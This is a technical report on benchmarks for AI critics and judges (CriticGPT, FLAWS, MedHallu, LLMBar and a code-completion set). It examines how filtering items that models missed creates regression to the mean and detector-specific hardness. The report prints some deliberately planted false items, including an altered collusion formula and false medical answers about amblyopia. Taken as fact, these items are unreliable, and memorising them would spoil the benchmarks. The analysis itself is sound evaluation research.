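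The comparison between people and models depends on which set of bugs a researcher uses. Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on detected bugs. Some of that narrowing is to be expected because the detected bugs are ones that a person had found. CriticGPT's training may also explain some of it, since the researchers found that the version without the search step had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

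In another experiment, the researchers looked for flaws that a person might have missed by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of those cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

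This could mean that people tend to miss the same flaws. But many of the answers may have been flawless, so 6% is not a catch rate, and the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out. A persuasive critique may also have swayed some reviewers.

Failed solutions to hard competition problems gave a different result from the inserted bugs. The researchers showed contractors one program that passed its tests and one that failed, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early critic did not significantly improve it. Both people and the critic struggled with these bugs, so they are better candidates for shared hardness than bugs that the critics usually caught and people usually missed.

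### Whether the method survived

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was beginning to bring models like CriticGPT into its rating process. Its later published work on code review still uses a trained critic but describes different data. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They credit CriticGPT with shaping their methods but write that it "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can read a whole code repository and run programs, and its designers accepted somewhat fewer catches in exchange for fewer false alarms.

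Trębacz and colleagues mention neither inserted bugs nor a requirement that a critic miss them. One of their tests selects in the opposite direction, using problems that an earlier reviewer model had flagged and people had confirmed. They limited the new reviewer's computation and measured how many of these problems it found. Even with little computation, it found a large share of the serious ones. A set of problems caught by one detector favours similar detectors, so this result probably overstates the share of all serious bugs that the reviewer would find. The researchers acknowledge that the test covers only problems people have already identified and cannot score anything new the reviewer reports.

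They also found that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz argued that fixed benchmarks are not enough for this work. Even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment on somebody else's code was correct. Trębacz described dismissing some of the reviewer's comments and discovering, after an hour of investigation, that they were right. Inserted bugs avoid this problem, but they are poor substitutes for the errors a deployed reviewer has to find.

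OpenAI's more recent guide, *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, shows developers how to set up a reviewer by giving GPT-5.5 written instructions. The guide is advice for users, so it isn't evidence about how OpenAI trains or tests the model. OpenAI may still use tampering internally, but the 2025 account gives no sign of it.

McAleese and colleagues had already named the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a key limitation of their work. They suggested training models to insert the bugs instead of paying people to do it, which they thought would produce mistakes closer to the ones an assistant usually makes.

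## FLAWS: errors in scientific papers that their own author model failed to find

Xi and colleagues used models instead of contractors to insert the errors in FLAWS, the benchmark they released in November 2025. GPT 5 wrote and filtered the errors in the smaller part, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same for the larger part. Each part therefore has one reference detector, which is the same model that wrote its errors.

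The final test included both models and three others that had no role in building the set. Each reference detector searched for errors it had already missed once, which is close to a retest, although several conditions had changed. Each also searched for errors the other had missed. Comparing the two results gives some idea of whether a filter makes errors harder mainly for the model that did the filtering.

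### How the models chose the errors

FLAWS started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the model listed the main claims that evidence could prove wrong. For each claim, it then rewrote one or more passages so that the paper no longer supported the claim. The model was told to introduce a mistake that an author might make and that a reader could identify from the text alone, but that a master's student who had not read the paper in depth would not easily notice.

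In one case, Gemini altered a paper about reviewers who collude to get assigned one another's papers. The original study used a formula in which a reviewer's bid for a paper doubled the match score between them. Gemini replaced the doubling with a fixed bonus of 0.1. A bonus that small would often fail to change the assignment, so the formula no longer supported the finding that colluders could obtain up to 30% of the papers they wanted. When Gemini searched the altered paper for the error, it returned four passages, none of which contained the formula. Grok 4 returned seven, and the sixth contained it.

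The errors went through a series of screens before they entered the benchmark. The model that wrote them also did the judging and searching, in fresh sessions with no memory of the earlier ones.

| Errors remaining after each step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the errors | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Model rejects invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Model rejects errors it considers too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
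| Program drops errors it cannot place in the paper | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Model searches once, and caught errors go | 1,560 | 632 |
| Program drops papers that no longer compile | 1,287 | 468 |
| Researchers draw one error per paper | 448 | 265 |

GPT 5 rejected 81% of its own errors as too easy, while Gemini rejected only 16%. At that step the model received each error with an explanation of what was wrong. Its judgement may have been poor, but it did not depend on whether the model happened to find the error in a search, so this step causes no regression to the mean.

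In the later search, a fresh session read the altered LaTeX source (the code that produces the typeset paper) and returned the passages it rated most seriously wrong. A program compared their wording with that of the altered passages and of others the error affected, and counted the error as caught if any pair was similar enough. Gemini caught 1,411 of 2,971 errors (47%) and GPT 5 caught 726 of 1,358 (53%).

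The two models tended to catch different kinds of error. Gemini caught 61% of its errors in algorithms and proofs but only 44% of its errors in assumptions. GPT 5 caught 53% of its errors in algorithms and proofs and 63% of its errors in assumptions. The models may have different strengths as detectors, or each may have written easier errors of one kind.

### A second search for the missed errors

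In the final test, Gemini found 23.4% of the errors in its own set, and GPT 5 found 30.9% of those in its own. Each had found none of these errors in the filter run.

Xi and colleagues ran the filter only once, partly because they expected a repeat to remove just "a small amount of additional errors". The test results suggest it would have removed more. If the catch rates from the test applied to all the errors that passed the filter, a second run would have removed about 365 of Gemini's 1,560 errors and 195 of GPT 5's 632.

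If the test had repeated the filter's conditions exactly, the formula for one noisy miss would give the share of each set's apparent hardness that was real. GPT 5's catch rate fell from 53% in the pool to zero on the filter run, then rose to 31% in the test, so about 42% of the drop would be real. For Gemini, the share would be about 51%. If detection probabilities also followed a Beta distribution, a second filter run would have lowered the catch rate on the surviving errors from 31% to about 22% for GPT 5 and from 23% to about 16% for Gemini.

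These are indirect estimates, and they depend on how much the changes between the filter and the test matter.

### What changed between the filter and the test

The prompt used for filtering stated that someone had altered the text to try to break one of the paper's claims. The test prompt was only a request for the most serious errors. A model given the first prompt can look for passages that conflict with a main claim, but with the second it may use its answers on weaknesses that were already in the original paper.

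Such weaknesses may be common. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, researchers ran GPT-5 on 50 research preprints and judged 136 of its 196 suggestions to be genuine inconsistencies. The papers in FLAWS had passed peer review, so they may contain fewer. Removing the hint almost certainly lowered the catch rate in the test, but nobody has measured by how much.

The models also read PDFs in the test instead of LaTeX source. Converting a PDF back to text can garble equations, which makes errors harder to notice and quoted passages harder to match. LaTeX source sometimes contains authors' comments and abandoned drafts, which could expose an alteration. A PDF shows the figures, though, and these might contradict an altered passage. Using PDFs probably lowered the catch rate overall.

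The test's scoring was more lenient than the filter's, which relied on similar wording alone. The test also counted a catch if a language model judged that a returned passage matched the error. Xi and colleagues had compared both methods with human judgement on 190 attempts to find errors in 19 other papers. People judged 42 of the attempts successful. The published rates correspond to about 48 successes when scored by wording alone and about 56 when the language model's verdict was added. An increase of that size would account for three or four percentage points of Gemini's catch rate and four or five of GPT 5's.

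Strict scoring also let some errors through the filter that the model had found. On those 190 attempts, comparing the wording missed about nine of the 42 correct catches and wrongly counted about 15 failures as catches. If the filter run had the same error rates, Gemini would have found about 22% of the errors in its filtered set during that run, and GPT 5 about 29% of those in its own. The true shares are probably lower, because a passage quoted from LaTeX source should match it closely. Even so, some of the apparent recovery in the test may come from errors that the model had already found.

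Drawing one error per paper may have raised the catch rate further. If a model caught nearly all the errors in one paper and few in another, each paper still contributed one error. The final set therefore gives extra weight to papers in which the model missed few errors, and those papers' errors may have been easier to catch than average.

Both searches allowed up to ten passages, so the number of guesses did not change. If only each model's top-ranked passage counts, Gemini found 7.6% of the errors in its set and GPT 5 found 6.8%. A reader who compared those figures with the filter run, which accepted a match anywhere in the list, would greatly underestimate the recovery.

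The missing hint and the PDFs probably made the test harder than the filter, while the scoring and the sampling probably made it easier. If the harder conditions made GPT 5 miss a quarter of the errors it would otherwise have caught, and nothing else changed, its true retest rate would be 41% and the real share 23%. If looser scoring were the only change, the true retest rate would be about 26% and the real share about half. The published results cannot narrow this range.

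Repeated runs on natural errors also suggest that chance affects which errors a model finds in long papers. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran ten models eight times each on 83 papers with errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro found 7.8% of the errors in one run and 25.9% in at least one of four. If every error had been equally easy to catch, four independent runs would have found about 28%, so an error this model missed once was almost as likely as any other to be found on the next run. OpenAI's o3 was more consistent, finding 18.4% in one run and 37.8% in at least one of four, well short of the 56% expected if all errors were equally easy to catch.

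A miss in FLAWS is probably better evidence that an error is hard than a miss in the other study, where the preview model caught so few errors that a miss hardly distinguished one from another. Gemini caught nearly half of its errors on the filter run, so the pool must have included many that were fairly easy for it, and discarding those would make the rest harder on average.

### Harder for the filter's own model or for every model

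All five models caught a smaller share of GPT 5's errors than of Gemini's. The table gives their catch rates with up to ten guesses and the fall in log-odds. The log-odds of a catch is the natural logarithm of the chance of a catch divided by the chance of a miss. Log-odds are more suitable than percentage points for comparing falls from different starting rates, such as 44% and 23%.

| Model | Gemini's 448 errors | GPT 5's 265 errors | Fall in log-odds | Standard error |
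|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| GPT 5 | 44.0% | 30.9% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The percentages come from Xi and colleagues, but the last two columns were calculated from those percentages for this report. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in each fall.

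The three outside models fell by 0.49 on average. Xi and colleagues obtained the same figure, with a standard error of 0.11, from a statistical model that left out every case where a model searched for its own errors. The two figures should agree, because without those cases GPT 5 and Gemini each appear with only one of the two sets, and only the outside models contribute to the estimated difference between the sets.

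The first set contains errors that Gemini missed, and the second contains errors that GPT 5 missed. If each filter had made errors especially hard for its own model, GPT 5 should have fallen more than the outside models from the first set to the second, and Gemini should have fallen less. GPT 5 fell by 0.56, slightly more than the outside models, but Gemini fell by 0.66, the most of the five.

Subtracting Gemini's fall from GPT 5's tests directly for detector-specific hardness, which would make the difference positive if it were present in either set. The difference is −0.10, with a standard error of about 0.27 if the two models' results are independent, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.42. Both models searched the same errors and probably tended to miss the same ones, so the true standard error is likely somewhat smaller. The difference is also negative when only a model's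 first one, three or six passages count, but those figures come from the same answers and add little evidence.

The interval is too wide to rule out a modest amount of detector-specific hardness, but it is evidence against a large amount. GPT 5's log-odds fell by 0.94 between its filter run on the whole pool and the test on the survivors, and Gemini's fell by 1.09. If both falls had come from hardness that affected only the filter's own model, the difference would have been about 2.0, which is about five times the upper end of the interval. The comparison is crude because the changed conditions also contributed to both falls.

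On its face, much of the hardness that remained after filtering seems to carry over between these two models. But the comparison assumes that neither model is especially good or bad at finding errors it wrote itself.

### When the author is also the filter

GPT 5 might be unusually good at finding its own errors. A fresh session would rate the same mistakes as plausible and choose the same places in a paper to put them, so it might look in the right places. The advantage of having written the errors could then cancel out the disadvantage of having filtered them, leaving a difference near zero even if the filter had created a good deal of detector-specific hardness.

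A model's own errors could instead be harder for it to find, which would exaggerate the effect of the filter. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models it tested failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when someone else appeared to have made them. But this problem may not arise in FLAWS, because the model reads a paper by other people in a fresh session, with nothing to mark the altered passages as its own work.

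The scoring is a smaller complication, because in each part of the test the model that wrote the errors also judged whether a passage matched the error. GPT 5 therefore judged all the answers on the GPT 5 set, including its own, and Gemini did the same on the Gemini set. If a judge were lenient with every answer, all five catch rates in its set would rise and the effect would largely cancel out of the comparison. But a judge that favoured its own answers would mainly raise its own catch rate, which would hide some detector-specific hardness.

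Having each model filter the other's errors as well as its own would separate the effects of writing from those of filtering. The published figures can't be used to separate them, because each error in FLAWS was filtered only by the model that wrote it.

For the same reason, the fall of 0.49 among the outside models does not measure how much hardness the final filter created. Xi and colleagues suggest that GPT 5 may write harder errors, or that Gemini may have removed fewer easy ones. The second explanation fits GPT 5's much stricter screen for easy errors, which removed 7,383 errors, ten times as many as its search did. If the errors it left were hard for all models, the screen could produce most of the difference between the sets without any selection on misses.

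Differences between the two sets' papers are a less likely explanation. The researchers had people check all five models' answers on 29 papers that appear in both sets. Both annotators agreed that the model had found the error in 41 of 145 searches for Gemini's errors (28%), but in only 22 of 140 searches for GPT 5's (16%). The sample is small, but the gap is at least as large as in the full benchmark.

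SPECS, a later planted-error set modelled on FLAWS, gives a rough idea of how detectable such errors are without a difficulty filter. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes the set, which was built to test the AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. An error only had to match the source text and leave the paper able to compile. A single review prompt caught 61% of the 144 errors of technical correctness, and the full review system caught 76%. In FLAWS, no model caught more than 44% of either set. Filtering would produce a gap in this direction, but it may not account for all of it, because SPECS used different papers and errors, and a judge model scored complete reviews instead of lists of passages.

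### Why GPT 5 still leads on its own misses

GPT 5 caught more of the errors in its own filtered set than any other model did, even though the set contains only errors it had missed before. A large lead before filtering is enough to explain this. On Gemini's errors, which were not filtered to keep GPT 5's misses, GPT 5 led DeepSeek by 4.7 percentage points and the other three models by at least 18. A filter has to create a lot of detector-specific hardness to reverse leads of that size. Chance misses do not help reverse them, because GPT 5 catches those errors on the next run.

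On its own set, GPT 5 leads DeepSeek by only 2.6 points, or about seven errors out of 265. Sampling error could easily account for this difference. It is clearer that the filter did not lower GPT 5's rank, because all five models are in the same order on both sets, with GPT 5 first and Gemini last.

GPT 5 also returned more passages per paper on its own set, an average of 8.4, against 7.7 for DeepSeek, 5.3 for Claude, 4.6 for Grok and 3.8 for Gemini. Longer lists give a model more chances to include the altered passage. This explains some of GPT 5's lead over Gemini, whose catch rate hardly rose after its fourth passage because it rarely returned more. Length does not explain the whole lead, since GPT 5 still came first when only the top passage counted.

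Longer lists can also produce accidental catches, because a model gets credit for pointing to the right passage even if it doesn't explain the error. Grok's successful list in the collusion example consisted mostly of passages about simplifying assumptions and synthetic data, so it may have picked the altered formula for a reason unrelated to the error. Accidental catches would make a filter's misses look more like bad luck than they are, because a model could "recover" an error in the test without understanding it. Running the same models on the unaltered papers would show how often they flag those passages anyway.

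Xi and colleagues repeated the process on 100 papers from other areas of computer science, such as security and software engineering, and ended up with 115 errors. GPT 5's lead over DeepSeek is much wider there, at 46.3% to 27.8%, but the two scores appear to cover different sets of errors. GPT 5's score matches 31 of the 67 errors that Gemini wrote, while DeepSeek's matches 32 of all 115. Gemini's 14.6% likewise fits 7 of the 48 errors that GPT 5 wrote. The researchers therefore appear to have left out each model's results on its own errors. If so, the extension offers no second retest of either filter.

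### Whether the planted errors were valid

Three machine-learning researchers checked the errors in the 29 papers common to both sets, with two of them judging each paper. They accepted all 29 of Gemini's errors and 28 of GPT 5's. The instructions for writing errors required that a reader be able to identify each error from the paper alone, and GPT 5's remaining error did not meet this requirement.

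Finding only one invalid error in 58 is reassuring, especially since filtering raises the share of invalid items. But the sample is too small to show that the share is negligible in each set. With one invalid error in 29, the true share in GPT 5's set could be as high as about 18% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At 18%, GPT 5's catch rate on the valid errors alone would be about 38% instead of 31%, and more of the set's apparent hardness would come from luck or faulty items.

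A larger share of invalid errors in GPT 5's set would also lower all five catch rates and look like shared hardness. A share of one in 29 is too small to produce the observed fall of 0.49, but a share near 18% could account for roughly half of it.

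## MedHallu and difficulty labels set by a panel of models

In FLAWS, a single model decided which errors to keep. To avoid relying on one model, which may have blind spots, a designer can test several and measure an error's difficulty by how many miss it. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with false answers to medical questions. Its set has 10,000 questions, each with a true answer and a false one labelled easy, medium or hard.

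### How an answer gets its label

The questions and true answers come from PubMedQA, a collection based on the abstracts of biomedical papers. The language model Qwen2.5-14B used each question, its true answer and the relevant text from the abstract to write a false answer of similar length. Three judge models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) then received the question and both answers, without the abstract, and each chose one as more accurate. A false answer was labeled easy if it fooled one judge, medium if it fooled two, and hard if it fooled all three.

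One of the hard answers concerns whether vision loss from amblyopia, or lazy eye, is permanent. The true answer says that older people who lose sight in their good eye can recover some vision in the weak one. The false answer says that the loss is permanent unless treatment begins in childhood, which sounds like conventional advice, while the true answer is a surprising research finding. A judge choosing between two answers can go wrong because the true one looks implausible, even if the false one is not especially subtle.

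The pipeline also checked that the false answer differed in meaning from the true one. A smaller language model scored how strongly each answer implied the other, and the false answer passed if the lower score was below 0.75. This check removes paraphrases but lets through correct statements that contain less information. Pandit and colleagues' example of an "incomplete" answer is "Penicillin kills bacteria", in reply to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. A judge that accepts this has not clearly made a mistake, so some incomplete answers may be invalid items. Incomplete answers also have the largest share of hard labels of any type, at 41%.

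### Three versions of the rule

The paper contains two statements of the rule for keeping an answer, and its printed algorithm implies a third.

- In the description of the method, an answer stays only if it fools a majority of the judges. An answer that fools exactly one judge would then fail, although the same passage defines such answers as the easy tier.
- In the implementation details, an answer stays if it fools at least one judge. All three tiers are then possible.
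- The printed algorithm asks the judges in turn and stops at the first one the answer fools. This shows that the answer fooled somebody, but not whether it would also have fooled the remaining judges, so it cannot produce the labels.

If no attempt at a question succeeds, the pipeline keeps the attempt most similar to the true answer and labels it easy. The easy tier would consist entirely of these fallbacks under the majority rule, but under the looser rule it would mix answers that fooled one judge with answers that fooled none.

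The looser rule is more likely. The tiers are roughly equal in size, so under the majority rule about a third of the set would have to be failed attempts. The printed algorithm is probably a simplification, because assigning the labels requires all three verdicts.

### What the retry loop does

When an answer failed, the TextGrad tool used GPT-4o mini to identify what made it detectable, and the generator tried again, up to five times. GPT-4o mini was also one of the judges, so the rewriting may have favoured answers that GPT-4o mini in particular is bad at detecting.

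Retries make the looser rule very easy to satisfy. Suppose each judge has a 20% chance of misjudging any false answer, independently of the other judges.

| The answer fools | In a single attempt | At least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one judge | 49% | 96% |
| At least two judges | 10% | 42% |
| All three judges | 0.8% | 4% |

A generator this weak would still fill almost the whole set with answers that had fooled a model. Of the accepted answers, 79% would be labeled easy, 20% medium and 2% hard. Retrying would not change those proportions, because the loop stops at the first success. The labels would be due entirely to chance, since on a fresh run each judge would catch 80% of the answers in every tier.

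Each of the five attempts produces a new answer, which needs only one round of verdicts to enter the set. The attempts are therefore not five runs of the filter on the same answer, so the earlier formula for repeated misses does not apply.

The loop also weakens the selection of questions. Suppose that on half of the questions every false answer has a 60% chance of fooling each judge, and on the other half only a 5% chance. If the designers made one attempt per question and discarded the failures, an accepted answer would fool a given judge 53% of the time on a fresh run. With five attempts the figure drops to 41%, because more of the questions with a 5% chance eventually produce an accepted answer by luck. With the fallback, every question stays in the set and the figure is 32.5%, the same as with no filter. The filter can make the set as a whole harder only by finding better false answers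 to the same questions. Its main effect is to sort the answers into tiers, and regression to the mean works in both directions. For the judges that set the labels, the hard tier should prove easier than its labels suggest, and any answers they caught by luck in the easy tier should prove harder.

The actual tiers suggest that the judges' mistakes overlap a good deal. If E, M and H are the numbers of answers that fool one, two and three judges, unrelated mistakes would make M² at least 3 × E × H, even if some judges were much better than others. With tiers of equal size, M² is only E × H. Fallbacks inflate the easy tier, but they would have to make up about two thirds of it to account for the difference.

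In a separate analysis, Pandit and colleagues generated 50 false answers per question and grouped them by meaning. Answers in the same group tended to get the same verdict from the detector. In one example, three groups made the same false claim, that a certain type of liver tumour is an early cancer. The two groups that cited reasons such as its lack of a fibrous capsule fooled the detector, and the one that cited its histological grade did not. If rewording an answer rarely changes the verdict, rerunning the judge on identical wording probably rarely does either. The researchers do not quantify this, but it suggests that the labels depend less on chance than in the 20% example.

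### The judges and the outside models

The final test gave each model one answer at a time and asked whether it contained false information. The results are F1 scores, which combine a model's catch rate with its precision, the share of its flagged answers that are false.

| Model | Role in building the set | F1, easy | F1, hard | Estimated catch rate, easy | Estimated catch rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
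| GPT-4o mini | Judge | 0.783 | 0.446 | 74% | 33% |
| Gemma2-9B | Judge | 0.693 | 0.347 | 60% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Judge | 0.733 | 0.402 | 67% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Wrote the answers | 0.773 | 0.483 | 79% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.679 | 0.372 | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.844 | 0.625 | 94% | 59% |

The catch rates are estimates based on F1 scores. If the test contains equal numbers of true and false answers, F1 equals 2r/(1 + r + f), where r is the catch rate and f is the share of true answers that the model wrongly flags. I calculated f from each model's overall precision and F1, and assumed it is the same in every tier. If models flag more of the true answers in the hard tier, as the amblyopia example suggests they might, the real catch rates there are somewhat higher.

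The three judges missed every hard answer during labelling but caught between 24% and 33% of them in the test. They caught at least two thirds of the easy answers during labelling and averaged 67% on them in the test. The gap between the tiers therefore shrank from at least 67 points to about 38. Regression to the mean probably explains some of this change, but the change of task could also have raised or lowered the rates.

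Models that took no part in the labelling also did much worse on the hard tier. GPT-4o's estimated catch rate fell by 35 points and Llama's by just over 30, slightly less than the judges' average drop. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to carry over to other models. No Llama model was on the panel, but GPT-4o comes from the same developer as one of the judges and may share its weaknesses, which a later section examines.

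In an appendix, Pandit and colleagues rebuilt a smaller set of 1,000 questions with Gemma2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B as judges alongside GPT-4o mini. Between the easy and hard tiers, these two models' F1 scores fell by 0.22 and 0.27 on the main set, where they were not judges, and by 0.23 and 0.26 on the rebuilt set. When Gemma2-9B wrote the answers instead of Qwen2.5-14B, the scores fell by 0.27 and 0.16. Joining the panel made no consistent difference, but results varied considerably between the three rounds of generation, so a modest effect could have been missed. Each round also produced new answers, so the rounds do not show how often a judge would give a different verdict on the same answer.

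The hard tier is hard mainly for a reader who lacks the abstract. With the abstract, the judges' F1 scores on hard answers rose to 0.76–0.77, and GPT-4o's rose to 0.811. Missing knowledge seems to explain more of the difficulty than subtle wording does. Doctors who knew the research might find many of these answers easy, but the study did not test people.

### What F1 hides, and what a change of task can do

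A model can get a respectable F1 score without distinguishing true answers from false ones. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.556 on the hard tier, better than all three judges. But its overall precision was 0.495, about what random flagging would produce, and by the same estimate it flagged 78% of the false answers and 80% of the true ones. A model that flagged every answer would score 0.667 on every tier, higher than the best hard-tier result of any model tested, GPT-4o's 0.625.

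*PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini et al., 2025) avoided this problem in a similar set of false Persian answers by reporting both the share of false answers a model caught and the share of true answers it accepted. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 81.3% of the false answers but accepted only 47.1% of the true ones. Dorna2, a model tuned for Persian, caught 4.4% of the false answers and accepted 96.7% of the true ones. Regression to the mean should be measured with the catch rate, but the acceptance rate is needed to check that a higher catch rate does not simply come from flagging more answers.

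*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier set with a single judge, shows how much accuracy can depend on the judging task. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question and then chose the more plausible one. The chosen answer did not have to fool anyone, so the set can include answers that ChatGPT would catch every time. When ChatGPT later judged whether a single answer was true or false, it was right 62.59% of the time. When it also saw the true answer for comparison, its accuracy fell to 49.19%, no better than guessing. If MedHallu's judges also found comparisons harder, some of their recovery on the hard tier came from an easier task.

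Hosseini and colleagues also used one judge, GPT-4o, to pick the most believable of three candidates. They scored each candidate as the probability GPT-4o assigned to "yes" minus the probability it assigned to "no". This removes the randomness of sampling a single answer, but the highest of three imperfect scores will still tend to be too high. The final test used the same prompt as the filter, so including GPT-4o would have come close to a retest, but it was not among the 12 models tested.

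Three people then checked every selected answer, and a majority had to agree that it was false. They rejected 171 of the 4,000 answers to questions, or about 4%. MedHallu relied on automatic checks, so its share of invalid items is harder to judge.

### The fool rate for code completions

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, wanted to train small models that complete a line of code as a programmer types. Such models often use functions or variables that do not exist. Three large OpenAI models wrote false completions, each containing an invented method, parameter, variable or import. A panel of three smaller OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini) judged them. A completion's fool rate is the share of judges that accept it as correct.

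Using separate models as judges avoids the problem in FLAWS, where the model that wrote an error also filtered it. But all six models come from one company and may share blind spots. MedHallu also describes the judges' task inconsistently. In the method section and the printed prompt, each judge assesses one completion, while the section on difficulty describes judges preferring the false completion to the real one. The prompt makes the first version more likely.

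Of 99,920 completions, 57.0% fooled all three judges, 26.4% fooled two, 12.0% fooled one and 4.6% fooled none. Three independent judges with the same average fool rate (about 79%) would all have been fooled by 49% of completions and would all have caught 1%. The judges therefore tended to be fooled by the same completions, but the overlap was limited. On average, a completion that fooled one judge fooled another 84% of the time, only five points above the average for the whole pool. Discarding every completion that one of these judges caught would make the set only slightly harder for the other two.

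Some of the overlap comes from false imports, 83.5% of which fooled the whole panel. Erfanian and colleagues note that a judge cannot verify a plausible package name without looking it up in a registry. Many of these completions may be impossible to detect from the code shown, which would make them invalid items for a detection test, even if they are useful for training.

The researchers then tested whether difficulty matters for training by training a model on 5,000 easy, medium or hard examples and measuring how often it reproduced the developer's exact code on a separate benchmark. The printed cut-offs for the three groups cannot be right, because they would leave either an empty medium group or fewer than 5,000 easy examples. An earlier version of the experiment used 16,589 examples per group, which is exactly the number of completions that fooled at most one judge. The medium group therefore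 probably contains completions that fooled two judges, and the hard group those that fooled all three.

The model scored 32.7% after training on the easy group, 37.4% after the medium group and 37.7% after the hard group. Erfanian and colleagues interpret this as a clear benefit from harder examples, but all three scores are below the 42.8% the model achieved before any of this training. In the earlier version with larger groups, the differences were under one point. Training on a random 5,000 examples from the same pool, more than half of which would have been hard, produced a score of 18.7%. With results this unstable, a five-point difference is weak evidence that the fool rate identifies better training examples. The training also used only the correct completions, not the false ones whose difficulty the judges had measured.

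## Flawed answers that fooled a language-model judge, shown to people

The older LLMBar benchmark tests more directly whether people also struggle with the cases a model gets wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) kept pairs of answers where ChatGPT had failed to favour the better one, then had people judge a sample. Two readers chose the same answer in 57 of 60 cases. ChatGPT chose the right answer about a third of the time, compared with half for guessing.

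The result suggests that a model can miss a flaw that is plain to a careful reader. But the researchers had also inspected every pair by hand before the readers saw it, which probably removed some of the pairs people would have found hard.

### A correct answer and an appealing one

Each item in LLMBar consists of an instruction and two answers, only one of which follows the instruction. The judge has to pick that one. In 100 "natural" pairs, both answers come from existing collections of human preferences. In the other 319, the "adversarial" pairs, the flawed answer tends to look better, for example because it is more polished or detailed.

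In most of the adversarial pairs, the flawed answer is a good answer to a different question. For 134 pairs, the researchers searched a dataset for a second instruction that resembled the first but asked for something else. A fairly weak model answered the first instruction, and a stronger model or a person wrote the flawed answer by responding to the second. For another 92, GPT-4 wrote the second instruction and ChatGPT answered it. In one of these pairs, the original instruction asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the flawed answer fluently explains "bigger fish to fry". GPT-4 wrote deliberately unhelpful answers for 47 pairs, and the researchers wrote the last 46 themselves.

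These flaws differ from a bug in a program or a false step in a paper because the whole answer is often off target and the judge sees a sound answer beside it.

### Eight votes and an inspection by hand

Zeng and colleagues filtered the candidates with four ChatGPT-based judges from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a toolkit that simulates human raters. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, which gave eight votes per pair. The researchers discarded a pair if most of its votes were correct, so a pair with four correct and four incorrect votes stayed.

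If the votes were independent, a pair that ChatGPT judged correctly 80% of the time would survive the filter about 6% of the time, compared with 64% for a pair on which it guessed. But the votes came from one model under four different prompts, so the errors probably tended to fall on the same pairs.

The tie rule also lets in pairs for a reason unrelated to the flaw. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in one order and wrong in the other. If all four judges did this, the pair would get exactly four correct votes and stay in the set. *AlpacaFarm* reports that simulated raters often prefer the first answer.

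The researchers then examined the surviving pairs and discarded or rewrote any that had a wrong label or no objectively better answer. One instruction asked for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The supposedly correct answer was 144, and the other answer gave only the general formula. ChatGPT's votes against 144 had counted as misses, although 144 is wrong. Filtering concentrates invalid items like this one, but the researchers caught it and changed the answer to 96. The published procedure doesn't filter pairs again after such edits, so some may never have fooled ChatGPT in their final form.

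### How people and judges did

For the human test, the researchers drew 80 pairs at random and gave each to two co-authors who had not curated the benchmark and did not know the labels. Each model judged all 419 pairs in both orders. The plain prompt asked only for the better answer. The combined prompt added rules about following instructions and told the model to write its own answer and a list of criteria before judging.

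| Judge | Natural pairs, plain prompt | Adversarial pairs, plain prompt | Adversarial pairs, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, June 2023 version | 79.0% | 32.0% | 38.9% |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 version | 82.5% | 39.0% | 44.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.0% | 32.6% | 43.4% |
| Falcon-180B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 51.3% |
| PaLM2 | 82.0% | 60.7% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 82.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

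The two experts agreed on 18 of 20 natural pairs (90%) and 57 of 60 adversarial ones (95%). Two people guessing at random would agree half the time. The natural sample is too small to show that the adversarial pairs were easier for the experts.

Zeng and colleagues compare the experts' agreement with the models' accuracy, but these are different quantities. Two people who were both drawn to the polished answer would agree and both be wrong. Similarly, on the 134 pairs built from neighbouring instructions, LLaMA-2-70B made the same choice in both orders 87% of the time but was right only 19% of the time.

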